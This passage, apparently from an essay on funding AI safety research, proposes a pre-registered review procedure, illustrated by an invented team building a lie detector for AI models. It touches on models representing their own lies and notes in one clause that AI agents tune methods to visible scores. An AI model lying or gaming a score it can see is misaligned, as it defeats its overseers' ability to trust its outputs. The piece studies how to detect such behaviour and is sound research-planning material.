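### A review procedure

In both cases, outsiders could not tell what result would have ended the work, because nobody had published one in advance. Google DeepMind's team had a better basis for deprioritising sparse autoencoders, since it had compared them with a simpler tool on a practical task. A funder can ask for something similar before paying for a project. The entries below are for an invented team of six that wants to build a lie detector for AI models.

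| Written before the work starts | Entry for the lie-detector team |
|---|---|
| What the route depends on | Successive models represent their own lies in a similar form |
| Prediction | A detector trained on one model will catch at least 80% of known lies in its successor, with no more than 5% false alarms |
| Simple alternative | A second model reads the transcript and guesses |
| Date of review | Nine months after the start |
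| Result that ends the work | The detector does no better than the simple alternative on two successor models |
| Result in between | One extension of three months, with a new test chosen now |
| Plan for the staff | Four move to monitoring AI agents, one stays, one writes up the results |

The prediction is useful only if sound and unsound routes would probably give different results. Suppose the funder gives the route a 30% chance of being sound. If a sound route would pass the test 80% of the time and an unsound one 20%, a pass raises the chance to 63% and a failure lowers it to 10%. If an unsound route would pass 60% of the time, a pass raises it only to 36% and a failure lowers it only to 18%. In that case, the team should look for a better test before spending nine months on this one.

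Palmer's study shows why a team should also check that its test can detect a success. The lie-detector team could train a model to lie in a way the team knows the detector can recognise. If the test misses even that success, the team can learn little about the route from a failure. Someone outside the team should choose the final test and keep it hidden, because people, like AI agents, can tune a method to a score they can see.

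How bad a result must be to justify moving people depends on what else they could do and how long they have. With five years left before the deadline, someone who needs six months to become useful on another route gains by moving if they would be at least 1.11 times as productive there. With two years left, they would need to be 1.33 times as productive, and with one year left, twice. Because the required gain in productivity grows as the deadline approaches, reviews should come early, while people still have time to use what they learn.

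If the detector passes the test, the team should still repeat it on every new model and record in advance what drop in accuracy would reopen the question. Otherwise the funder may move everyone to other problems just before the method stops working.

This procedure doesn't suit conceptual research well. Conceptual researchers often can't name an experiment that would prove them wrong, and Wu and O'Connor point out that scientists may disagree about what the evidence shows even when there is plenty of it. MIRI tells donors that it wants the freedom to try odd things with a small chance of success, without justifying each one exhaustively. A funder can allow for this by setting a deadline and a budget instead of a numerical target, and by asking for work that others can judge. A theorist might have two years to produce a definition that at least one other group uses, or a proof that a particular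 approach can't work. If the theorist produces neither, the funder stops paying for that direction but can still fund the same person to work on another.

People rarely report honestly on a project if they would lose their jobs when it fails, so the plan for the staff matters. The funder can promise six months' pay after a negative result and judge the team on whether it tested the route well. It should also say where people could go next, and avoid sending them all to the current favourite. The person who stays on the old route keeps the code and skills in use and watches for a reason to start again, such as a new kind of model to which the original objection doesn't apply.
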